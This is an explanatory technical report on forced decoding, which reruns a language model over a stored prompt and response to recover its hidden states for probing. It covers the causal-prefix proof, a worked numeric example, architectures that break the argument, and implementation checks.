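# Forced decoding: recovering a language model's hidden states from a prompt and a finished response

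## What is forced decoding, and why recover hidden states after a response has been written?

Forced decoding runs a language model over a prompt and a finished response without generating new text. At each position, the next token comes from the stored response, regardless of what the model would have predicted. As the model processes the text, it computes a vector for each token at each layer. These vectors are the model's hidden states. A researcher who saved the text of a response but not its hidden states can use forced decoding to recover and study them.

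Labelled data makes this worth doing. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, write news summaries, turns of dialogue and restaurant descriptions from source material in the prompt. They counted anything in a response that contradicted the source material or went beyond it as a hallucination, even if it was true. Three annotators marked the smallest spans in each response that someone would have to change to make it faithful, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. In one case, the source article forecast 13 to 19 named storms, including six to nine hurricanes, but the model wrote six to 11 hurricanes in its summary. The label is useful because it marks the error in a summary that is nearly all right.

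Suppose a researcher now wants to know whether the model's hidden states contain a sign that the number is wrong, but nobody saved them. Running the prompt again to record them will usually produce a different summary. CH-Wang and colleagues drew each token at random from the two that the model rated most probable, so even a 20-token response could have come out in about a million ways ($2^{20}$). The new summary may give the right number of hurricanes, leave hurricanes out, or contain a different error, so the marks made on the old summary can't be carried over to it.

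Labelling the new samples from scratch is possible but would take a lot of work. The dataset held about 10,600 sampled responses, and three people had to read each one against its source. They agreed only moderately on whether a response contained any hallucination, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.39 and 0.55 across the three tasks (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Annotators in a second round might label even the same text differently. It is much better to keep the text and labels and recompute the hidden states.

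### How a language model writes, and what it leaves behind

A language model works on tokens, which are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that a tokeniser splits text into. It generates text autoregressively, one token at a time, with each token depending on all those before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard design, the decoder-only transformer. Each token is converted into a vector, which a stack of $L$ layers then updates. In each layer, self-attention brings in information from other positions and a feed-forward step transforms the result. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^{l}$.

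Of all these vectors, only one feeds directly into the choice of the next token: the last layer's state at the last position. A matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ turn it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\Pr(\,\cdot \mid t_1,\dots,t_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W h_i^{L} + b}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_i$ are the tokens so far, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a low one concentrates it on the most probable tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while top-$k$ sampling draws from the $k$ most probable. The chosen token is appended to the sequence, and the model runs again.

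Self-attention in these models uses a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The software sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Each token contributes two vectors to attention, a key and a value. Later positions reuse these vectors, so the software stores them in a KV cache, adding one pair per layer for each new token.

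With the cache, the model works in two phases. During prefill it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, since they are already known. It then runs one decode step for each token it generates. Xiao and Zhu note that computing power limits the speed of prefill, whereas memory traffic limits the speed of decoding, because every step reads the cache. Decoding usually takes longer than prefill.

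According to *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026), standard decoding relies only on the final layer and discards the hidden states of all lower layers once it has computed the final one. Nothing later in the generation needs those states, because the KV cache holds the keys and values computed from them, which are enough for attention. A log of an ordinary conversation with a model therefore contains only text, unless someone arranged beforehand to record more.

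The usual instrument for studying hidden states is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text or of the model. The simplest probe that CH-Wang and colleagues trained has the form

$$p(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th response token lies in a hallucinated span, $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state at that token, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. They fitted a separate probe to the output of each attention step and each feed-forward step, two per layer. Their reason for looking inside the model at all was that hidden states may carry information, such as the model's confidence in what it is writing, that a classifier working from the text alone could not get at directly.

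Training a probe requires many pairs $(\mathbf{h}_i, y_i)$, where the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ and the label $y_i$ must belong to the same token of the same text. An archive of annotated responses contains all the labels but no hidden states.

### What happens in a forced run

The researcher joins the prompt $u$ and the stored response $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into one sequence and passes it through the model. At every position, the model computes its hidden states and, at the last layer, a probability distribution for the next token. In generation, the next token would be chosen from that distribution, but in forced decoding it is always the stored one, even if the model gave it a probability of one in a million.

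Xiao and Zhu set out nearly the same procedure for another purpose, which is to compute how probable a given response is. They pass prompt and response through the layers position by position, read off the probability of each response token in turn, and add up the logarithms:

$$\log \Pr(x \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(x_i \mid u, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In this report, forced decoding means running this calculation and saving the hidden states it produces. The same run also gives the log-probabilities with almost no extra computation, which is useful because they are a common measure of a model's uncertainty.

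Because all the tokens are known in advance, the model can process the response in parallel, just as it processes a prompt during prefill. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a single forward pass defines the states at all positions, because with causal attention each state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. For the same reason, the recovered states match those of the original generation.

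Some researchers use forced decoding even when they generate the text themselves and could record the hidden states during generation. In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), a study of how hidden states move as models reason, the model first writes a completion of up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding. A second pass then processes the prompt and completion together and records the final-layer states. The stated reason is to avoid ambiguities in what the software returns when it reports hidden states step by step. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and a completion of $T$ tokens, the second pass gives one matrix with $P+T$ rows, and each row clearly corresponds to one token. The analysis starts from the row for the last prompt token, which the model uses to predict the first token of its answer.

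*The Geometry of Thought* calls its second pass "teacher-forced", and many others use the phrase in the same loose way. Strictly, teacher forcing is a training method. The tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery illustrates it with the line "Mary had a little lamb". Given only a start marker, an untrained model might predict "a". The training program computes the error, discards the "a" and feeds in "Mary", so that the model makes its next prediction from the correct text and not from its own mistake. Forced decoding runs the same forward computation, but keeps the hidden states instead of using the error at each position to change the model's weights.

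A second related technique is prefilling a response, which shares little but its name with the prefill phase described above. A researcher supplies the opening of an answer, such as its first sentence, and lets the model continue. The computation is forced decoding up to the end of the supplied text. The model then generates new text, which it never does in forced decoding, and labels made for the old text don't apply to the new text.

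Recovering hidden states from text is easier than the word "recovering" may suggest, because one forward run of the model computes them. The inverse problem, working out the text from the states, is a separate research topic and the subject of *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. The algorithm in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses forced runs to recover a prompt from left to right. Given the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next token, computes the hidden state each would give, and keeps the candidate whose state matches the given one.

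Forced decoding requires access to the model's internals. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that people without privileged access cannot probe models that are available only through closed interfaces. Someone with an archive of labelled responses from such a model cannot recover its hidden states unless the model's owner runs the forced decoding.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of making a system process a known output predates today's language models. In forced alignment, a speech recogniser takes a recording and its transcript and finds when each word begins and ends.

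Machine translation researchers adopted both the idea and the name. The phrase-based systems of the 2000s cut a source sentence into phrases, translated each one and put the results in order. To better estimate how probable each phrase translation was, Wuebker, Mauser and Ney (2010), in *Training Phrase Translation Models with Leaving-One-Out*, ran their normal decoder (the program that searches for the best translation) on the source sentences of their training data and constrained it to produce the human translations. With the output fixed, the decoder only had to find the best way to divide the two sentences into matching phrases, and counts of those phrases gave the new estimates. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2013) similarly used forced decoding to compute the derivations that lead to a given translation, then trained their system on those derivations.

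Zhang, Utiyama and colleagues used forced decoding for scoring in *Improving Neural Machine Translation through Phrase-based Forced Decoding*. They took several candidate translations from a neural system, had an older phrase-based system compute a score for producing each one, and reranked the candidates by that score. The phrase-based system might be unable to produce a translation that the neural system had written, because it can build only sentences that its phrase table allows. Wuebker and colleagues had met the same problem with human translations. Their decoder found no alignment for roughly 5% of the training sentences, so they dropped those sentences.

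Transformer language models do not have this problem. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, so any sequence of tokens is possible. No search is needed either, because a given sequence of tokens leads to exactly one set of hidden states.

The other origin of forced decoding is work on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their output back in as input. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, named teacher forcing. They described it as replacing a unit's actual output with the teacher's signal in subsequent computation, and said the technique was already in frequent use. A patent by Jaeger (2008), *Method for supervised teaching of a recurrent artificial neural network*, is closer to present practice. Jaeger's method forces the outputs of a large, randomly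 initialised recurrent network to follow a desired signal, records the activations of all the hidden units as it does so, and then uses the recordings to compute new weights for the connections to the output units. Modern practice follows essentially the same steps, but uses a stored response in place of the desired signal and a probe in place of the new output weights, so the network's own output doesn't change.

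CH-Wang and colleagues apply the term almost in passing to a language model's hidden states. They note that the states depend on the prompt $u$ and the part of the response $x$ generated so far, and add that the states "may be reconstructed from the string pair (u,x) via forced decoding".

To recover the original hidden states, a forced run needs the same tokens as the original prompt and response, and matching the text doesn't guarantee this because the same string can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. For example, a tokeniser might split a long word into two tokens when the model originally wrote it as three. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that in decoder-only transformers different inputs almost surely lead to different hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* adds that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, meets the conditions for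 such a proof. A forced run over the wrong tokens will therefore almost surely give different states from the original ones. Injectivity alone doesn't determine how large the difference is, and for some probes it may be too small to matter.

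## Why does one pass over a finished response reproduce the states of its generation?

Forced decoding recovers the original hidden states because, in an ordinary causal transformer, each state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The proof is short, but several kinds of language model, many of them from 2026, break at least one of its premises.

### The argument, layer by layer

Li and Pandey (2026), in *InferScale*, prove the result for a practical purpose. Their system stores the keys and values of text that many requests share, so that the model doesn't have to process the text again each time. They write the decoder-only transformer as a recurrence:

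$$h_i^{0}=\mathrm{Embed}(t_i),\qquad h_i^{l}=U^{l}\!\left(h_i^{l-1},\,\{(k_j^{l},v_j^{l})\}_{j\le i}\right)$$

Here $U^{l}$ stands for all of layer $l$'s computation, including attention and the feed-forward step. The key $k_j^{l}$ and the value $v_j^{l}$ are projections of $h_j^{l-1}$, the state one layer down at position $j$. Layer $l$'s computation at position $i$ therefore depends only on states from the layer below, at position $i$ or earlier.

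The proof is an induction over layers. At layer 0, the state at position $i$ is the embedding of token $t_i$, which depends only on that token and, in some models, on its position. Now suppose that at layer $l-1$ the state at each position $j$ depends only on tokens 1 to $j$. The model computes the state at layer $l$ and position $i$ from the states below it at positions 1 to $i$. Each of those depends on tokens 1 to $i$ at most, so the new state does too. Repeating the step up to the last layer gives

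$$h_i^{l}=F_i^{l}(t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

for every layer and position, where the model's weights determine the function $F_i^{l}$. During generation, the model computes $h_i^{l}$ when the sequence is exactly $i$ tokens long. In a forced run, the later tokens are already there, but they don't appear in the formula.

Li and Pandey's theorem shows that a model computes the same states for the second part of a sequence whether it processes the whole sequence in a single pass or first processes the first part alone, keeps its keys and values, and then uses them to process the second part. Generation repeats this two-step procedure, with all the tokens so far as the first part and one new token as the second, so applying the theorem once per response token gives the equivalence for a whole response. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives a shorter version of the same induction, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate,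 and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls the property "causal prefix invariance".

The theorem requires that the position encoding depend only on a token's index and that the computation be deterministic, which rules out dropout (a training technique that sets random values to zero) and random routing between parts of the model. The variant of attention doesn't matter. The theorem also assumes exact real arithmetic. *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026), which uses a similar induction for a different architecture, warns that changing the shapes of the matrices can change the rounding, and how much this matters has to be measured.

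### Why the sampling settings don't matter

Temperature, top-$k$ and the random seed are used only after the last layer, to choose a token. The sampler passes only that token to the next step. A token has the same embedding whether it was an improbable draw at a high temperature or the greedy choice.

Two runs with different seeds that produce the same text therefore have the same hidden states. The states can be recovered even if an archive doesn't record the sampling settings. A forced run also gives the scores, but calculating the probability with which the sampler drew a token requires applying the original temperature and top-$k$ to them.

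### Why the cache never needs revising

KV caching relies on the same property. *Lexico* (2024) notes that software can cache the keys and values of earlier tokens because they don't depend on later tokens. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows this in the attention matrix, which has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. A new token adds a row at the bottom and a column on the right. The causal mask makes the new column zero everywhere except in the new row, so the existing values in the rows above don't change.

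*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes generation as a process with a memory. If $c_t$ is the cache after token $x_t$ and $o_t$ is the last layer's state at that token, each step computes

$$(c_t, o_t)=f(c_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In an ordinary model, the update from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ only appends a new key and value at each layer. Caching and forced decoding are both correct because later tokens don't change earlier keys and values. If they did, a model would produce different text with a cache than without one.

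### A worked example

A model small enough to compute by hand shows how this works. Its tokens are numbers, and each of its two layers updates a position's value by adding the mean of all values up to and including that position. The prompt is 1, 2 and the response is 4, 3.

In generation, the model first processes the prompt. Position 1 starts at 1, becomes $1+1=2$ at layer 1 and $2+2=4$ at layer 2. Position 2 starts at 2, becomes $2+1.5=3.5$ and then $3.5+2.75=6.25$. The model uses 6.25 to choose the next token, which turns out to be 4. By now the cache holds the values 1 and 2 from layer 0, and 2 and 3.5 from layer 1. These are all that the new position needs:

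$$4+\frac{1+2+4}{3}=6.33,\qquad 6.33+\frac{2+3.5+6.33}{3}=10.28$$

From 10.28 the model chooses 3, and the next step gives

$$3+\frac{1+2+4+3}{4}=5.5,\qquad 5.5+\frac{2+3.5+6.33+5.5}{4}=9.83$$

From 9.83 the model chooses an end marker, and the software stops without processing it.

A forced run has all four tokens from the beginning, so it can compute a whole layer at once. The running means of 1, 2, 4, 3 are 1, 1.5, 2.33 and 2.5, and adding them to the tokens gives layer 1. The running means of layer 1 are 2, 2.75, 3.94 and 4.33, and adding them to layer 1 gives layer 2.

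| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.33 | 5.5 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 6.25 | 10.28 | 9.83 |

Generation fills in the response part of this table column by column, and the forced run fills in the whole table row by row. Each cell has the same inputs in both cases, so the order doesn't affect the result. Real attention works on vectors and gives some earlier positions more weight than others, but it computes the weights from those same earlier positions, so each cell still depends on the same cells.

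The argument rests on three premises about the model and the software that runs it:

- Nothing passes from one step to the next except the tokens and what the model computes from them.
- No position draws on later positions.
- The parallel pass computes the same function as the decode step.

Dropping each premise has different consequences for what a researcher can recover, and at what cost. The mask is the easiest to start with.

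### If positions can draw on later tokens

Without the mask, each layer in the worked example adds the mean of all the values in the sequence. With only the prompt present, position 2 ends at 6.5, and the model uses this to choose the 4. Position 2 then ends at 9 once the 4 is added, and at 9.5 once the 3 is added. A single pass over the finished text gives only the 9.5, so it doesn't recover the 6.5 from which the model chose its first response token. To recover the states behind every response token, a researcher would have to run the model on the prompt alone, then on the prompt and one response token, and so on, with one full pass for each token.

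Diffusion language models have no causal mask by design, so every position can draw on every other. In the common masked variety, the response begins as a row of blank symbols. At each step, the model processes the prompt and the whole response, then replaces some of the blanks with tokens. It might fill in the twelfth token before the third.

The finished text doesn't show the order in which the blanks were filled, and that order affects the states. Suppose the unmasked toy model represents a blank as 0. If it fills in the 4 first, it processes 1, 2, 4, 0 at the next step and position 2 ends at 7.25. If it fills in the 3 first, it processes 1, 2, 0, 3 and position 2 ends at 6.5. Both orders produce the same text. A response of 20 tokens, filled in one at a time, has $20!$ possible orders, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$.

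Recovery is still possible if the log records which positions the model filled at each step. The researcher rebuilds each partly filled response and runs the model on it, which takes one pass per generation step. Some samplers also erase tokens and refill their positions, in which case the log must include the erased tokens.

Encoder-decoder models, the standard design for machine translation, also have a part without a causal mask, but they keep the equivalence. The encoder processes the source sentence, where every position can draw on every other, and the decoder writes the translation. Xiao and Zhu note that each target token depends on the source sentence and on the target tokens before it. The source sentence is complete before the decoder starts and doesn't change, so the encoder's states are the same at every step. The decoder still uses the causal mask. A forced run therefore needs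 one pass of the encoder over the source and one pass of the decoder over the translation.

### If something other than the tokens enters the computation

In Li and Pandey's own system, a complete log of the text is not enough to reproduce the states. The system keeps facts from a user's past conversations and adds the relevant ones to new prompts. To prepare a fact, it runs the model over the fact together with a few earlier turns, then saves only the fact's keys and values. Later it inserts these into the cache for a new prompt, which contains the fact but not the earlier turns.

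Li and Pandey prove that the saved keys and values match those of an ordinary run if the same tokens come before the fact. If even one token differs, they generally don't match. A forced run over the new prompt would therefore compute different keys and values for the fact, and different states at the positions after it. On LoCoMo, a benchmark about remembering long conversations, the system answered 60.3% of questions correctly with 50 facts per prompt, while a system that inserts the facts as ordinary text answered 63.3% correctly. Li and Pandey attribute the gap to this difference in context.

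Software that alters the cache during generation causes a similar problem. An ordinary model only appends to the cache, but the design in *Bottlenecked Transformers* also consolidates it periodically, and *Lexico* compresses the keys and values. A forced run has to make the same changes at the same points. Otherwise it recovers states computed from a different cache than the one used during generation.

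Other models pass vectors from step to step where an ordinary model would pass tokens. *The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) describes one of these, Coconut, in its review of related work. A model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Coconut replaces part of that text with continuous vectors and feeds them back in as inputs. These steps produce no tokens, so a forced run over the visible text skips them, and the states after the gap are wrong. If the model computes each vector deterministically from what came before, a researcher who knows how many there were can recompute them by running the model step by step. If the method adds random noise to the vectors, the researcher needs a saved copy of either the vectors or the noise.

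### If the parallel pass computes a different function

A forced run also recovers the states of a response generated with speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one parallel call. This check is itself a short forced run, because the main model computes its states at the drafted positions from the drafted tokens. The software then keeps the tokens that pass and discards the others along with their cache entries. The states at the accepted tokens are the ones the model would have had without drafting.

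*Feedback Shortcut* (2026) explains why this check breaks down in a family of recent designs called latent-feedback transformers. These models feed the last layer's state at each position into the input of the next. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) writes the input at position $t$ as

$$u_t=e_t+W\,\mathrm{rms}(h_{t-1})$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the last layer's state at the previous position, $\mathrm{rms}$ is a normalisation and $W$ is a learned matrix. When the model checks several drafted tokens in parallel, each position needs a state that the same call is still computing.

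The induction over layers fails for the same reason, because the input to the first layer at position $t$ now depends on the last layer at position $t-1$. An induction over positions still works. The states at position 1 depend only on the first token, and if the states at positions 1 to $t-1$ depend only on the tokens up to $t-1$, then the states at position $t$ depend only on the tokens up to $t$. The text still determines every state, but the model has to compute the states one position at a time. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026), which feeds back a state from a chosen upper layer, notes that reproducing the chain exactly would require unrolling the model step by step over the full sequence.

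That is too slow for training, so these designs approximate the chain with several parallel passes. The first pass uses no feedback, and each later pass uses the states from the pass before. The worked example can show how well this does. Restore the causal mask, and add to each token's value a tenth of the layer-2 value at the previous position. The layer-2 values are then:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
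|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 10.28 | 9.83 |
| Pass 2 | 4 | 7.15 | 11.77 | 12.15 |
| Pass 3 | 4 | 7.15 | 11.93 | 12.44 |
| Pass 4 | 4 | 7.15 | 11.93 | 12.47 |
| Step by step | 4 | 7.15 | 11.93 | 12.47 |

Each pass makes one more position exact because, as *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) puts it, the feedback travels one token farther with each pass. Recovering the exact states for a 1,000-token response could therefore take as many passes as there are tokens in the whole sequence, but the errors shrink much faster than that. At position 4, the result is 21% too low after the first pass and less than 3% too low after the second. Real models seem to behave similarly. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* reports that two to three passes come close to the exact values. In the experiments of *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), passes beyond the third changed neither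 the hidden states nor the validation loss.

Whether approximate states are good enough depends on the use. Cai and colleagues added latent feedback to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open-weight model, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. This training requires computing the probability the model assigned to each token it sampled, much as in forced decoding. When they used three parallel passes, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems improved for the first 100 steps, then fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. A few passes therefore aren't always enough, though probes may still work on approximate states because, unlike probing, training can amplify small errors from one update to the next.

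Ignoring the feedback altogether would be much worse. When Cai and colleagues removed it at every position, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 70% to zero. An ordinary single pass over such a model's text omits the feedback, so it would return states from a computation that can't solve problems the model can.

Their remedy for the collapse would also work for recovering states. During sampling, the software saves the vector that the model carries from each token to the next. The training program then feeds the saved vectors back in, and a single parallel pass reproduces the original computation, provided the weights haven't changed since sampling. The vector has 2,560 entries, so at two bytes each, a solution of 15,800 tokens, the average length on AIME 2024, needs about 80 MB of storage. Someone who has only the text can instead run the model one token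 at a time, which is slower than a parallel pass.

Latent feedback can also be easy to overlook. *Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small router to an existing model without changing the model's weights. The router selects what the deeper layers have computed and adds it to earlier layers. In one of its two modes, the additions carry over to later tokens. A researcher who runs the text through the original model, without the router, gets the wrong states even though every layer has the right weights.

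### Models that compress the past into a fixed-size memory

Attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention replaces this growing list with a single matrix $S_t$, which it updates at each token and combines with the token's query $q_t$ to give the output $o_t$:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

The toy model could do something similar by keeping a running sum and a count. After three tokens the sum at layer 0 is 7. The fourth token makes it 10, and dividing by 4 gives the same mean of 2.5 as before.

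Such a model still depends only on earlier tokens. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma et al., 2026) explains that the matrix after a chunk of tokens is a linear function of the matrix before it, plus a constant. Software can therefore process the tokens within a chunk in parallel without approximation. The same holds for Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, more elaborate designs that also let old content fade from the matrix. Forced decoding works on all of these just as it does on an ordinary transformer.

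Test-time-training layers go further and use a small neural network as the memory. For each token, the layer takes one step of gradient descent on the network's weights $M$, so that the network learns to produce the token's value when given its key:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla\ell_t(M_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ measures the error on token $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The gradient at each token depends on weights that all the earlier tokens have changed. If the memory is linear, software can rearrange the updates and compute them in parallel, but if it is nonlinear, there is no exact way to do this.

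Loo and colleagues' ParaTTT approximates the nonlinear case. It guesses the gradients at all tokens, computes how the memory would have developed, and uses the result to improve the guess. It normally does this twice. The model uses this approximation in training and when it processes a prompt, but applies the exact update when it generates, so the prompt and the response go through slightly different computations.

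Loo and colleagues measured the difference with what amounts to forced decoding. They fed held-out documents through the exact update one token at a time and compared the predictions with those of the parallel method. In one test, the exact update processed a whole document of about 4,000 tokens. In another, the parallel method processed 16,000 tokens and the exact update processed the next 16,000. The table shows how much the exact update raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It also shows how often the two methods agreed on the most probable next token when each processed a whole document.

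| Model | Perplexity increase, 4K document | Perplexity increase, 16K after 16K | Agreement, 4K document | Agreement, 32K document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M parameters | 2.4% | 4.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 1.3B | 5.1% | 10.4% | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| 1.3B, five rounds late in training | 1.9% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| 1.3B, random number of rounds in training | 1.1% | 1.7% | 94.5% | 88.1% |

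The exact update predicts worse than the approximation because the models learned their weights with the approximation in place and adapted to it. For comparison, the parallel and step-by-step versions of Gated DeltaNet, which compute the same function, agreed on 99.0% to 99.3% of tokens. Using ten rounds of refinement instead of two raised the basic 1.3B model's agreement on the shorter documents to 94.7%, still well below Gated DeltaNet's. All these figures compare predictions, so they don't show how much the hidden states change or whether a probe's output would change.

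To recover the states of a ParaTTT response, a researcher has to repeat both steps of the original procedure. They run the prompt through the parallel method with the same number of rounds as before, then run the response through the exact update one token at a time. A single parallel pass over everything would produce the wrong states for the response, and using the exact update from the first token would produce the wrong states for the prompt.

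An approximation causes no such problem if the model uses it in both phases. TTT-MLP, an older design, processes tokens in blocks of 16 and computes all the gradients in a block from the weights at the start of that block. In Loo and colleagues' tests, it uses the same blocks during generation. A forced run that keeps the blocks aligned reproduces the states because its memory differs from the result of exact gradient descent in the same way.

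### Models that vary how long they compute

A recurrent-depth model runs each token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. A fixed number of repeats doesn't affect the argument, because it only makes the network deeper. *Attention Latent Feedback* mentions one such model, Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines Lab, which runs its middle blocks three times for each token. The argument is harder to make if the number of repeats varies from token to token.

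*FlyingStart* (Li, Lu and Ni, 2026) studies this in Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose four-layer core starts from random noise and runs up to 32 times per token. To save time, the software can stop repeating the core once the state changes by less than a set fraction $\epsilon$ between repeats. It then keeps only the keys and values from the last repeat. With $\epsilon=0.085$, the core ran between ten and eleven times per token on average, and accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was not significantly lower than with all 32 repeats.

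In this model, the random seed does affect the hidden states directly, but the text of a response records neither the noise nor the number of repeats. A forced run at full depth gives most tokens about three times as many repeats as they originally had. It also processes all positions in parallel, so the third repeat at one position uses the third repeat at earlier positions, whereas in generation it would have used their finished keys and values.

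How much this matters depends on how fast the states settle. In Huginn they approach a fixed point that doesn't depend on the starting noise, and each repeat reduces the distance to it by a factor of about 0.745. After ten repeats roughly 5% of the initial distance remains, and after 32 less than 0.01%. Li and colleagues prove that a token which stops at threshold $\epsilon$ is within a relative distance of

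$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

of its fixed point, where $\rho$ is the factor by which the distance shrinks. For $\rho=0.745$ and $\epsilon=0.085$ this comes to 25%, although they put the typical distance at about $\epsilon$ itself. A full-depth forced run would thus usually land within about a tenth of the original state, relative to its size. The proof treats the earlier positions as given, however, and so leaves out any error in their keys and values.

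For an exact match, the log would have to include the starting noise, and the forced run would have to process tokens one at a time with the same stopping rule. If a fixed starting point replaces the noise, the log needs only the tokens, because they then also determine the number of repeats. FlyingStart comes close to this for response tokens by computing each starting point from the current token and the previous token's final state. This makes generation faster and, as a side effect, removes the noise from that part of the computation.

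## How is it done, and what must match the original run?

Forced decoding takes only a few lines of code. The hard part is rebuilding the exact input the model had when it wrote the response. If the system prompt is missing or one token has changed, the run still finishes without an error and returns hidden states of the right shape, but for a different text.

### The procedure

The researcher needs the token IDs of the prompt and the response, which are the integers that stand for tokens inside the software. The steps are:

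1. Join the saved prompt IDs and response IDs in their original order, along with everything the software inserted around them.
2. Pass the whole sequence through the model once, with gradients switched off. Only training needs gradients, and tracking them makes the software keep many intermediate results in memory.
3. Record the hidden states at the chosen layers.
4. Keep the rows that belong to the response.
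5. If the labels apply to whole responses, pool the rows into one vector, for example by averaging them.

```
P, T = len(prompt_ids), len(response_ids)
ids  = prompt_ids + response_ids

with gradients_off():
    out = model(ids, return_hidden_states=True)

for layer in chosen_layers:
    states[layer] = out.hidden_states[layer][P : P+T]

logp = log_softmax(out.logits[P-1 : P+T-1])
compare(logp at each response_id, logged_logp)
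```

Pooling early saves space but limits what a probe can do later. Besides their linear probe, CH-Wang and colleagues trained one that learns its own weighted average. At the $i$-th response token, it combines the states of all response tokens so far:

$$\bar{\mathbf h}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_{i,j}\mathbf h_j,\qquad \alpha_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf q^{\top}\mathbf h_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{i}\exp(\mathbf q^{\top}\mathbf h_k)}$$

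Training updates the vector $\mathbf q$, which changes the weights, so a researcher who has kept only a plain average for each response can't train this probe.

The last two lines of the code check the result. If the software logged each token's log-probability during generation, the recomputed values should match the logged ones up to rounding. This tests most of the setup at once, because each value depends on the weights and on every earlier token. If the values agree for 200 tokens and then diverge, the fault is probably near token 200. If they disagree from the first token, the fault is in the prompt or the model. Some software logs the values after applying the temperature and top-$k$, and the recomputed scores then need the same adjustments before the comparison.

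Many archives have no logged probabilities, but the sampling settings allow a rougher check. If the response was generated greedily, each stored token should be the model's most probable choice, apart from a few near-ties that rounding can reverse. CH-Wang and colleagues sampled from the two most probable tokens, so every stored token should rank in the top two in a forced run over their data.

### Which position holds which state

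Suppose the prompt fills positions 0 to 4 and the response fills positions 5 to 7. The token at position 7 is either an end marker or the last token generated before a length limit stopped the generation.

| Position | Token | When generation computes its state | What the model chooses from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Prompt | Prefill | Nothing |
| 4 | Last prompt token | Prefill | First response token |
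| 5 | First response token | First decode step | Second response token |
| 6 | Second response token | Second decode step | Third response token |
| 7 | Third response token | Never | Nothing |

The state that produced the first response token is at position 4, inside the prompt. The state at position 5 is the first one that depends on that token. Generation stops once the model has produced the token at position 7, so the software normally doesn't compute a state there. A forced run does compute that state, which is a valid function of the text but didn't produce any of the response.

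In the code, the slice `P : P+T` returns positions 5 to 7, and `P-1 : P+T-1` returns positions 4 to 6. The right slice depends on the question. CH-Wang and colleagues paired each token's label with the state at that token, here positions 5 to 7. Their sampler picked at random between two candidates, so the state one position earlier can't show which one it picked. A probe on positions 4 to 6 would have to predict an error before the model had written it. In the hurricane example, it would have to flag the wrong number from the words before it.

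In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that directions estimated from prompt states are a poor substitute for directions estimated from response states. This doesn't count against forced decoding, which processes a response in the same way as a prompt, because the two sets of states came from different positions. They recorded response states at each decode step as the model generated, but only one state per prompt, at its last token. In the example above, the response states would come from positions 5 and 6, and the prompt state from position 4.

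They looked for directions along which the states vary in every one of several tasks, and then removed those directions during generation. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions, the edited state is

$$\tilde h = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

In one test on Llama 2 7B Chat, removing 48 directions at layer 10 lowered average accuracy across seven multiple-choice benchmarks by 19.5 percentage points when the directions came from response states. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points with directions from prompt states and by 0.3 with random directions. The response and prompt directions were also nearly perpendicular, with a mean angle of about 80 degrees between them.

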